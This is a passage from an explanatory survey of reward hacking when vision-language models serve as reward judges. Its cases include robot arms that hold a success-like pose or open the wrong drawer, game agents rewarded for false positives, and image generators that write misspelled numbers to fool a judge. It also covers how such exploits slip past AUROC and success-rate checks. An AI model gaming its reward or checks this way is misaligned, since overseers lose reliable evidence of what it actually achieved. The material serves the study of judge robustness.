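Here *c* is the picture's similarity to the requested goal, *c*′ is its similarity to each goal in turn, and τ is a temperature that controls how much small differences count. The agent received a reward of 1 if *p* exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The episode ended at the first reward, so the agent could be rewarded for a false positive at most once per episode.

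The softmax is useful because raw similarities differ little. *ReCAST* (2026), a paper on training image generators, notes that the cosines between CLIP-style image and text embeddings fall within a narrow positive band. As a hypothetical example, suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the requested goal and 0.25 to each of nine negatives. At τ = 0.01, the softmax gives the requested goal a probability of 94%.

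Negatives also make some mistakes harder to exploit. In the drawer task, a robot that opens the upper drawer would no longer score well just because the scene contains an open drawer, provided that "open the upper drawer" is on the list and matches the picture better than the instruction does. But the probability depends only on differences between similarities, so it would still be 94% if the similarities in the example were 0.15 and 0.10. A picture that matches the instruction badly can therefore pass if it matches the negatives even worse. The list also can't protect against kinds of failure that nobody thought to include.

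Baumli and colleagues tracked the true reward from the simulator, which the agents never received. It rose along with the judge's reward, with a "systematic gap" between the two. They observed no overoptimization, which they call reward hacking, "within the training budget". This doesn't rule out exploitation, because false positives can rise alongside successes, as they did in the drawer example.

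The size of the gap doesn't resolve this either, because the published curves compare the judge's reward during training with the true reward on held-out tasks. An agent might do worse on held-out tasks even with a perfect judge, so some of the gap may not come from the judge's errors.

Here too, increasing the judge from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved its precision and recall on a fixed set of recorded episodes from the house, and agents trained against the more accurate judges earned more true reward. Wording also mattered on the phone, where a description of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", worked better than an instruction to open the app. Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP learned from image captions, which describe what is in a picture.

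### An arm that never touched the handle

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer case of a policy learning the wrong behavior. A simulated robot arm received a reward of 1 for completing a task, plus a small similarity reward at each step. In one task, the arm had to open a door by pulling its handle. The policy learned to move the gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. It never opened the door during training, so it never received the reward for success.

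Fu and colleagues call such rewards "fuzzy" because they capture the rough meaning of a task but get details wrong. The policy can learn this pose even if an open door would score higher, because every attempt it learns from is a failure until the arm first opens the door. The researchers describe the policy as stuck in a local minimum. More training against the same reward may not free it, since small movements away from the pose can lower the score even if fully opening the door would raise it.

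Adding similarity scores did modest harm overall across ten tasks from Meta-world, a standard set of simulated robot arm tasks. Agents trained on the success reward alone had an average success rate of 37%. Adding scores from LIV, a vision-language encoder built for robotics, lowered it to 28%. Door opening fell from 50% to 0% and window opening from 80% to 40%, but reaching for a target improved from 60% to 80%. With CLIP in place of LIV, the average was 38%, about the same as with the success reward alone. Each task had only five seeds, so the difference on any one task could easily be due to chance.

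The result was much worse without a separate reward for success. Fu and colleagues ran Rocamonde and colleagues' method, which uses only the similarity reward, and it failed at all ten tasks. These included closing a drawer, which agents had learned perfectly from the success reward alone. Adding goal-baseline regularization made no difference. These runs were only a tenth as long as the humanoid runs, but the failures still show that the humanoid results don't carry over to robot arms without further work.

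Fu and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. The first part, reward alignment, leaves the encoder unchanged but passes its text and image embeddings through two small trainable networks before comparing them. Training pushes the scores of frames from successful episodes above those of frames from failed ones by at least a set margin. It also pushes the scores of later frames in a successful episode above those of earlier ones. Before the first success, there are no successful frames to compare, so the method ranks frames from failed episodes by how close their embeddings are to that of a goal image.

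The second part, relay RL, is for stuck policies. In each episode, the main agent takes turns with a second agent that learns only from the success reward. This can move the arm away from a position that the judge overrates and help it reach its first success by chance. The second agent stops taking part once there are enough successful examples.

Relay RL alone raised the average from 28% to 54%, and both parts together raised it to 76%. The full method reached 70% with CLIP as the encoder, and the LIV version also reached 70% without the goal picture. However, reward alignment needs a reliable signal of which episodes succeeded. The method can speed up learning when that signal is available, but it doesn't make training on similarity scores alone safe.

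### False positives in longer tasks

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied agents that followed written instructions through multi-step tasks in the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter and the grid world Minigrid. A similarity judge rewarded the agent for matching the current instruction until the total reward for that instruction reached a cap, then moved on to the next. An agent could therefore collect the full reward by staying in states that only partly matched the instruction.

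Huang and colleagues blame two weaknesses of cosine similarity. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close even though the outcomes differ. Similarity is also insensitive to the order of steps and to missing steps. To test this, the researchers took matching pairs of trajectories and instructions and broke the match by playing the frames backwards, inserting "do not" into the instruction, swapping two steps or cutting one out. The judges still gave high scores, even though the researchers had fine-tuned them on examples from these games.

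In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards across large parts of the map, including for falling off cliffs. They tended to favor easy rewarded actions, such as moving in a certain direction, over harder ones that needed good timing. Huang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. Their maps show that false positives were common during training, but there is no comparison with the untrained agent, so we can't tell how much optimization had increased their frequency.

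The trained agents did badly. The table gives results for Pixl2R, a CLIP-based judge that uses only the current frame. DEIR is an exploration bonus that rewards an agent for unfamiliar observations, regardless of the instructions. The last three methods, involving "one-time reward" and BiMI, are the researchers' remedies. Scores combine success rates on many subtasks. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

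| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Judge | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Judge and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Judge with one-time reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Judge with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Judge with BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

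In Minigrid and Crafter, the agents would have done better without a judge. In Minigrid, the judge also cut the benefit of exploration from 55.5 to 17.3. In Crafter, 98% of the test examples that Pixl2R accepted were correct, so its static accuracy was a poor guide to the problem. But the judge may not be the only cause of the Crafter result. Huang and colleagues found that their fixed list of instructions also held agents back there, for example because it didn't account for zombie attacks.

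Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner test with a simulated judge for Montezuma's Revenge. The judge read the agent's position directly from the game, and the researchers added errors on purpose. They combined it with a different exploration bonus, which by itself was enough for the agent to reach the goal in every run. With a perfect judge, the agent still always succeeded and learned slightly faster. When the judge also gave small rewards for getting near each target, the success rate fell to 73%. When it rewarded later instructions before the agent had completed earlier ones, the rate fell to 17%. In that version, the agent kept trying to walk to the final door without first fetching the key.

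This is the strongest evidence of exploitation in the paper, because only the judge's errors differed between the runs. It also shows that exploration alone is not quite the right baseline. Even with a perfect judge, an agent without the exploration bonus learned more slowly than one that only explored, because the exploring agent found a shortcut that the instructions left out.

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage than false negatives. In the simulation, an agent with only the exploration bonus, which is equivalent to one whose judge misses every success, did much better than the agents with false positives. False positives were also worse in a second experiment, which either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or gave a reward of 0.1 to the same percentage of irrelevant states.

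That comparison is somewhat uneven. Suppose a game has 20 subgoals worth 1 point each and 2,000 irrelevant states. Removing 10% of the correct rewards subtracts 2 points, while giving 1 point to 10% of the irrelevant states adds 200. The result is still relevant to real judges, because an agent passes through far more irrelevant states than subgoals, but it doesn't show that one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

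### How BiMI works

Huang and colleagues designed BiMI (binary mutual information) to make false positives rarer and reduce the reward they bring. It takes a set of trajectories that match their instructions and sets a threshold at the similarity score that 90% of them exceed. An agent whose score passes the threshold receives a single reward of 1, and the judge moves on to the next instruction. The agent therefore no longer gains reward by staying in a state that only partly matches the instruction.

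The threshold guarantees that the judge will accept about 90% of correct trajectories, as long as they resemble those in the set. It gives no guarantee about how many incorrect trajectories will pass, because the method sets it without using any.

The mutual-information term deals with instructions that the judge accepts too readily. After each round of training, the method counts how often each instruction passed the threshold in the previous policy's rollouts and calculates its share of the total, *p*. The reward becomes

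max(*b* − *p*, 0),

where *b* is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 if not. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 60% of all acceptances, it pays only 0.4 the next time, while an instruction that accounts for 2% pays 0.98. An exploit that becomes more common therefore becomes less profitable. So does a legitimate success, since the formula can't tell them apart.

BiMI tripled the Pixl2R agent's score in Minigrid and raised it by 14% in Montezuma's Revenge. Adding exploration raised the Montezuma's Revenge score further, to 0.267, compared with 0.174 for exploration alone. In Minigrid, the combination scored barely higher than exploration alone.

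The mutual-information term worked poorly in Crafter because it reduced the reward for actions that agents must repeat to survive, such as drinking water. The one-time reward improved the Pixl2R agent's score from 9.4 to 10.7, but adding the term lowered it to 8.0. The best Crafter score with any judge was 13.1, from combining BiMI and exploration with a second judge that looks at several frames. An agent with no judge and no exploration bonus scored higher, at 16.8.

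## What happens when the policy draws the image itself?

Image generators give the clearest evidence that a policy can learn to trigger a judge's perceptual errors. In one early experiment, a generator learned to write a number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. The failures reported in recent experiments are mostly less striking, such as garish colors and malformed objects. It is often unclear whether the judge rewarded those flaws or just failed to penalize them.

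### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each of these steps as a decision. The generator in the paper took 50 steps, so making one picture is a rollout of 50 actions. At step *t*, the state is the prompt, the step number and the noisy picture *x*ₜ, and the action is the slightly cleaner picture *x*ₜ₋₁. The reward is zero until the last step, when the judge scores the finished picture.

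Splitting the process up makes the mathematics manageable. Reinforcement learning has to make high-scoring outputs more probable, but the probability of a whole picture under a diffusion model is impractical to compute. The probability of one step is easy, because the model predicts a mean μ and the sampler adds bell-curve noise with a known variance σ². The log-probability of the step is

−‖*x*ₜ₋₁ − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant.

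If the finished picture scores above the average for its prompt, the update moves each of the 50 means towards the noisy picture that the sampler drew, and if it scores below average, away from it. The sampler's randomness therefore provides the exploration, and the algorithm needs only a number from the judge.

Newer methods such as Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO combine this set-up with GRPO's group-relative advantages, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) explains. Video generators can learn the same way, with one reward for the whole clip.

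The generator does not have quite full control over the pixels. Black and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4, which denoises a compressed version of the picture and then uses a decoder with fixed weights to turn the result into pixels.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Black and colleagues used LLaVA, an open chat model that accepts images, to reward pictures that matched their prompts. They asked it "what is happening in this image?" rather than asking for a score, then compared its description with the prompt using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The reward was high if the description covered everything in the prompt.

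This worked well for prompts that combined 45 animals with three activities, such as playing chess. The generator got better at "a dolphin riding a bike", which it had never managed before training, because it learned from the other prompts. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like. The researchers suggest that animals doing human activities appear mostly in cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA recognizes simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the judge's limitations shaped the style, but a high score for a cartoon dolphin on a bike isn't a false positive, because the picture still satisfies the prompt.

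Results were worse for prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to add lettering that loosely resembled the number, and LLaVA interpreted this lettering as the number in the prompt. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

The exploit was probably easier to learn than counting. *Advantage Weighted Matching* reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a much later model, gets the number of objects right only half the time on GenEval, an automated test of whether images contain what their prompts describe. Flow-GRPO raised that to 95%, so reinforcement learning can teach a generator to count when the reward checks the objects themselves. However, GenEval also supplied the reward, so the 95% is not an independent result.

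The turtle picture, an illustration from an appendix, is strong evidence that such an exploit is possible, but it doesn't show how common the exploit is. Black and colleagues don't report how often lettering appeared before and after training, or how long the generator took to learn it.

In an experiment described in the same appendix, the researchers trained a generator without a KL penalty on four prompts against ImageReward, a vision-language model fitted to human preferences. They checked the pictures with a separate predictor of aesthetic ratings. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures, or about 100 rounds of training. They call the overoptimization significant but not severe, and report it for only this prompt. The check was also weak, because the predictor is a simple linear model on top of CLIP embeddings and estimates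 how attractive a picture is, not whether it contains four wolves.

When the reward was the size of the compressed image file, the generator ended up producing noise with no recognizable content. Noise does compress badly, so this wasn't a judge's error. But the result shows that reinforcement learning can take a generator very far from ordinary pictures if the reward keeps rising along the way.

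### A judge that reads

Black and colleagues call the turtle exploit a typographic attack. Goh, Olah and colleagues had already reported the weakness in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), which found that CLIP uses text in a picture to classify it. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes their best-known example, an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label, which CLIP classified as an iPod. Symbols can have the same effect, and CLIP classified a poodle as a piggy bank when the researchers put dollar signs on its picture.

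CLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, and a word written in a picture can help with that as much as the object it names. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces CLIP's reliance on written words to particular components inside the model and suppresses those components without retraining.

The size of the lettering also matters. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) reports that a small "bike" label on a photograph of a Model T only lowered CLIP's confidence in the right answer, while larger "mountain bike" or "oxcart" labels changed the answer. A gradual effect like this would help reinforcement learning find the exploit, because faint or misspelled lettering could slightly raise the generator's reward, and further training could then make the lettering clearer.

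Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured in *SCAM* how far newer models share the weakness. They photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it and asked each model to choose between the object and the word. They also tested the same photographs with the word covered. Across 99 CLIP-style models, the visible word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

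| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP encoder, as used inside LLaVA | 99% | 34% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 98% | 58% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 99% | 58% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% |

All three LLaVA models use the same image encoder, so the encoder can't explain the improvement in the largest one. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute it to the larger language model. The encoder evidently still passes on enough information to identify the object, and a better language model makes more use of it.

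Newer versions have since replaced the two commercial models in the table and may do even better. But this test is easier than judging images during training, because each photograph contains one fixed word that nobody optimized. During training, a generator can try thousands of wordings, sizes and positions and keep whatever scores well.

### What newer generators learn

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared how different judges affect one generator, Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from discrete tokens instead of denoising it. They trained it for about 3,000 steps against each judge. The first judge, HPS, is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. The second, Grounding DINO, is an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt. The third, ORM, is a fine-tuned chat model that assesses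 whether the picture matches the prompt.

Each judge's score rose when that judge supplied the reward, while other measures fell. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and its metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes centered on the requested objects, with lower scores for aesthetics and human preference. With every judge, the pictures often had structural flaws, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

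To find out whether the judges were responsible, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt, and human annotators judged one image flawed and the other clean. The researchers also tested the trained generators on a separate benchmark, WISE. The table shows both sets of results.

| Judge used in training | Pairs where it preferred clean / tied / preferred flawed | WISE: match with prompt | WISE: realism | WISE: aesthetics |
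|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| HPS | 108 / 0 / 94 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 / 143 / 13 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| ORM | 39 / 149 / 14 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the generator exploits a blind spot shared by all these judges. The pairs do show a blind spot, but Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score, and when the scores differed, the clean picture usually scored higher. A judge that gives the same score with or without a flaw doesn't directly push the generator towards it. The flaws may have spread as a side effect of something that did raise the score, such as making objects larger or more obvious. The case for exploitation is stronger for HPS, which scored the flawed picture higher in almost half the pairs and also rewarded the oversaturated colors.

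The WISE results also complicate the account, because every trained generator scored higher than the starting model on all three measures. For Grounding DINO and ORM, the held-out measures moved in opposite directions, as aesthetic scores fell during training but WISE's aesthetic score ended above its starting value. Because there is no single trusted reference measure for pictures, the same run can look like progress or overoptimization, depending on the measure.

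The training algorithm can magnify small scoring errors. In one of the pairs, HPS gave 0.329 to a clean picture of shoes and a chair and 0.336 to a flawed one. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the spread of scores within the group. If seven pictures score 0.329 and the eighth scores 0.336, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if the judge had accepted it and rejected the others. Wang and colleagues list this magnification among the causes of reward hacking in image generators.

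Their survey also collects stranger examples, including blank images, motionless video clips and 3D objects with several front faces, which satisfy a judge that looks at one flat view at a time. Generators rewarded for legible text have produced huge lettering that spoils the picture. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of this training method, the sampler can also contribute. Too much randomness during denoising leaves grain in the finished picture, which a judge may score as fine texture.

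Two generators can also earn the same reward with pictures of different quality. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compares Flow-GRPO with a method that adds an adversarial reward. Both raised the accuracy of text in pictures from 58% to 91%, but the adversarial method's pictures got better ratings for aesthetics and overall quality.

Score and quality also diverge for video generators. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) describes training the video model HunyuanVideo 1.5 against a fixed judge, VideoAlign. Adding a KL penalty usually made the videos look better but lowered the reward, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking in the runs without the penalty. Putting more weight on whether the video matched its prompt reduced the artifacts. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) adds that the judge becomes less able to distinguish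 between the generator's videos as training goes on. With GRPO, tiny errors in the score would have the most influence at that point.

Some training against vision-language judges seems to go well. In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026), a language model wrote code for animations, and three vision-language models voted on 4–12 questions about each resulting video. After reinforcement learning, human raters agreed with the model judges 86.9% of the time on the largest policy's output, and agreement had also been high before training. The researchers found no clear evidence of reward hacking. That agreement rate doesn't rule it out, because the remaining 13% could be mostly false positives. The policy also had less freedom than an image generator because it had to draw through working code, although code can also put words on the screen.

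### From gradient search to a robot's camera

Someone with access to a judge's weights can fool it without reinforcement learning, by calculating how a small change to each part of the picture would affect the score and then changing every part at once. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) shows pictures made in roughly this way, by repeatedly adjusting an image to raise its CLIP similarity to a prompt. The pictures for "peas", "corn" and "flower" contained the words themselves. Gradient search and reinforcement learning thus produced the same exploit with different judges and generators.

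A generator trained by reinforcement learning receives only one score per picture, which is less information than gradients provide. It has to move from its usual pictures to an exploit in steps, each of which must score well enough to be reinforced. That should favor exploits close to things it already draws, such as lettering and bright colors, over the precise pixel patterns that gradients can find. But gradients don't always raise the score more in practice. Black and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning method with one that uses the aesthetic predictor's gradients to steer each picture as the generator makes it. For the prompt "wolf", steering raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14, while reinforcement learning raised it to 6.63.

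A robot has far less control over the image its judge sees than a policy that draws the image. Its policy may also be a diffusion model, but in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) the denoising produces motor commands instead of pixels. The robot therefore has to change the image through physical action, and would need a pen or a label to write "open" on a closed drawer.

Physical scenes can nevertheless trigger the typographic error. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers bearing the name of the requested object around a simulated home. A robot that used CLIP to recognize objects was misled in 40 of the 59 episodes where the researchers could attribute the failure to the stickers, and sometimes it delivered the wrong object. The robot saw the stickers from uncontrolled angles, and nobody had optimized their appearance. But the researchers placed the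 stickers, CLIP was part of the robot's perception and not its reward, and no policy learned to seek the stickers. The researchers had also modified the robot to rely on CLIP, because its standard object detector can't read text.

This shows that adversarial frames can occur in a robot's world, but not that a robot would learn to produce them. Strictly speaking, an adversarial frame scores well because of something a person wouldn't accept as evidence of success, such as a misleading word or a meaningless texture. The failures documented in robot experiments are easier to understand, because a person who watched only a few frames might also mistake them for success. Fu and colleagues' arm held the pose it would have had after opening the door, and in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, the judge's reward rose during training on a nut-assembly task that the robot never completed.

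A convincing demonstration would need a scene with something the policy could exploit, such as a movable label. The policy would also have to learn to bring it into view when trained on the judge's reward, but not when trained on the simulator's record of success.

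## Do robot policies learn to look successful on camera?

Robot policies learn behavior that a judge wrongly scores as success. In the best-documented cases, they stop at a stage that resembles the finished task or carry out the instruction on the wrong object, rather than tricking the camera.

### A nut that never ends up on its peg

The clearest example is in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a paper about writing better instructions for judges. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model with no special training in judging robots. It received the instruction and a few frames from the episode so far, and answered 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 if not. Across five training runs, the judge's reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. All of that reward came from false positives, often when the arm had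 only picked up the nut.

The researchers designed this run to make the problem visible. The judge scored every time step, so the policy could collect reward from the same mistake repeatedly. In their other experiments, the judge scored only the end of each episode, because querying it at every step would be impractical on a real robot.

Before training, the researchers tested the judge on clips of every length cut from three successful demonstrations, labelling each clip by whether the nut was on the peg at the end. The judge accepted 5.3% of the unfinished clips, which looked like a low false positive rate, but it accepted only 0.6% of the finished ones. On these demonstrations, a robot arm would therefore have earned more reward by stopping early than by finishing.

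Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge's weights alone and rewrites its instruction. A second vision-language model looks at a demonstration, the current instruction and some clips that the judge got wrong, and proposes a new wording. The method keeps the new wording if it raises

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

The weight is small because the researchers consider false positives more harmful than missed successes. But with a weight this small, an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search can get stuck on it. The researchers therefore ran ten searches of 100 steps for each task and kept the best result. The table shows how the judge's answers changed on four tasks.

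| Task | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nut onto peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Square nut onto square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, since the search used the same few demonstrations that supplied the clips. Still, training policies with the new instructions raised success rates in simulation by up to 40% over the original wording. On a task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the new instructions worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. A physical arm also learned to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written success test.

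Some of the new instructions describe the demonstrations better than the task. Under one instruction for closing a box, the judge should answer 1 if the gripper has lifted the box off the table and a green dot is visible on top, with no mention of the lid. Policies trained on the alternative instructions still reached similar success rates, perhaps because they also learned from demonstrations of the correct behavior and rarely tried anything else. A policy that explored more widely might learn to earn the reward by lifting the box without closing it.

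### Opening the wrong drawer

Every failure in those demonstration clips was an unfinished attempt. A robot can also complete the task on the wrong object, the failure Luo and colleagues studied with their three-drawer cabinet.

The policy was a diffusion policy, which generated each burst of movement by removing noise in five steps, much as an image generator produces a picture. Training adjusted all 252 million parameters of the denoising network. The starting policy succeeded in 17% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed and pulled the upper drawer further open. That drawer was already partly open when each episode began, which may have made this an easy mistake.

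Luo and colleagues trained the policy against two judges, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. In control runs, they rewarded the policy for how far open the middle drawer ended up, up to the distance that counts as success. They tested every trained policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer opened further, whatever the outcome |
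|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The difference between Robometer and the control is large compared with the variation between runs. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five control runs. Three more runs with each reward on a second machine gave similar results. The two sets of policies ended up about equally far from the starting policy in KL divergence, so the Robometer policies didn't open more wrong drawers simply because training had changed them more. Wrong-object failures also rose by 11.1 points under Robometer's published training recipe, which rewards progress at each step and stops the episode once the judge rates success as highly likely.

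Even the rise in success is partly misleading. Across all eight Robometer runs, the robot also opened the upper drawer in about half of the extra successes. The share of attempts in which it opened the middle drawer but not the upper one rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 in the control.

The policies showed the same behavior on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet for a Franka Research 3 arm and tested the starting policy, three Robometer policies and three control policies without further training. They ran 120 trials per condition.

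| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 25 points. But each Robometer policy made the mistake in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, and each control policy in only 3 to 5. The policies had learned the mistake in simulation, so the trials show that exploitation carries over to a real arm, but they don't show what would happen if the policies also trained in the real world. The judge does make the same error on real video, where it gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of .59 and its genuine successes only .34.

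Luo and colleagues looked for the source of the error by scoring the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", scores fell to almost zero. When it was "open the top drawer", Robometer still scored attempts that had opened the middle drawer higher (.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (.60). RoboReward-8B also favored the middle drawer, but by a small margin. The scores evidently depend on whether a drawer has opened, and largely not on which drawer the instruction names. The policy could therefore earn reward by opening an upper drawer in full view of the camera, without disguising anything.

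### Why the usual checks passed

Before training, a careful user would test whether the judge can tell successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge that scores at random gets 0.5.

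Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was .850, which looks respectable. Against wrong-object failures alone it was .539, barely better than a coin flip. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average:

AUROC for all failures = λ × AUROC for wrong-object failures + (1 − λ) × AUROC for other failures,

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy failed 424 times in 512 attempts, and 72 of those failures were wrong-object failures, so λ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC for the other failures, most of which made little progress, was .914. The formula gives 0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850. If the judge had ranked *every* wrong-object failure above *every* success, the overall figure would still have been about .76.

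Something close to that happened in a second version of the experiment, which used a different drawer layout and a policy already trained against both judges. Across nearly 21,000 attempts, Robometer usually scored wrong-object failures higher than successes (an AUROC of .372), and the policy had opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts. Robometer's overall AUROC was .813.

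The other usual check is to watch the success rate during training, and here it rose. In the second layout, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five runs, 302 of the attempts that had achieved nothing became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Another 45 attempts changed from successes to wrong-object failures, but this was nearly cancelled out by the 50 that changed from wrong-object failures to successes.

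Training against the same judge can also lower the success rate. Luo and colleagues ran a restricted form of training that froze the diffusion policy and learned only which of 24 fixed noise sequences to start it from. In two runs that used GRPO with Robometer as the reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-object failures rose to 54 and 53. A graph of the success rate would have revealed the problem in these runs. With the simulator's measure as the reward, the same method reached 54 and 58 successes, so the policy was well able to do the task.

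The restricted experiments also included LIV, the similarity judge built for robotics. The task was to stack a red cube on a block, with a blue cube nearby as a decoy. LIV's score rose in all four runs, but success fell and the policy stacked the blue cube more often. Policies trained on the simulator's measure learned the task but got lower LIV scores than the starting policy.

### How often robot judges err without any training

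The drawer results depend on one particular error. Broader tests have measured how often judges are wrong about robot videos, but none of the videos came from policies trained against those judges, so the tests don't measure exploitation.

Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. A person verified the correct mark, from 1 to 5, for each episode. Their own RoboReward-8B was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 marks. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained specifically on robotics data, came eleventh, with an average error of 0.91. These averages count marks that are too low the same as marks that are too high, so they don't give the rate of false positives.

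Some of the Gemini model's mistakes were basic. It gave 5 out of 5 to an arm that missed a drawer handle and left the drawer shut, but 2 out of 5 to an arm that pulled the drawer open. It also gave full marks for putting a toy monkey on a towel when the gripper was still holding the monkey in the air.

The better judge was also much more useful in training. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned policies on a physical arm and tested each in 20 trials per task.

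| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In simulation, they found a correlation of .83 between a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set and the success rate of policies trained against it. They conclude that static accuracy is a good guide to a judge's usefulness. That seems right for success rates, and the drawer experiment doesn't contradict it, because their comparison measures only success. In the drawer experiment, RoboReward-8B raised success by 5.9 points but raised wrong-object failures by twice as much, so a test that counted only successes would have recorded an improvement.

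It is also unclear why the policy trained on the Gemini model's marks barely learned to move the monkey. The marks may have taught the arm to hover over the towel, or they may have been too erratic to teach it anything. To tell which happened, we would need to count hovering attempts before and after training, but Lee and colleagues report only individual examples. The same doubt applies to the simulated tasks in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, where policies trained on RoboReward achieved almost nothing. The researchers there suspect that RoboReward judges simulated robots poorly because it was trained on videos of real ones.

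RoboReward's trouble with wrong objects is surprising given its training data. Most robot datasets contain only successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues created failures by changing the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might be paired with the instruction to clean the pot and given a mark of 1. They also cut videos short to show partial progress. When a smaller version of the judge was trained without these two additions, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 marks. Yet on the drawer task, RoboReward-8B still gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures the same average score as its successes, 0.95 out of 1.

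According to Luo and colleagues, the Robometer paper had already reported that RoboReward gives high scores to robots that act on the wrong object, and that these scores reinforced the wrong behavior during training. Robometer turned out to have the same weakness. Luo and colleagues suggest training judges on more examples of the *same action* applied to a different object in the scene. Changing the instruction, for example to "clean the pot", doesn't provide such examples.

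Judges can also give the same video different scores when only the wording of the instruction changes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* tests this with 2,390 robot trajectories and 21,673 paraphrased instructions, about nine for each trajectory. The researchers discarded a paraphrase if any of three language models found a difference in meaning. The benchmark treats scores of 1 and 2 as failure and scores of 4 and 5 as success. The table shows results for the most demanding paraphrases, which turn a description of an action into a description of the finished state or the reverse.

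| Judge | Trajectories marked as both failure and success | Paraphrases that reversed the original verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 26% |
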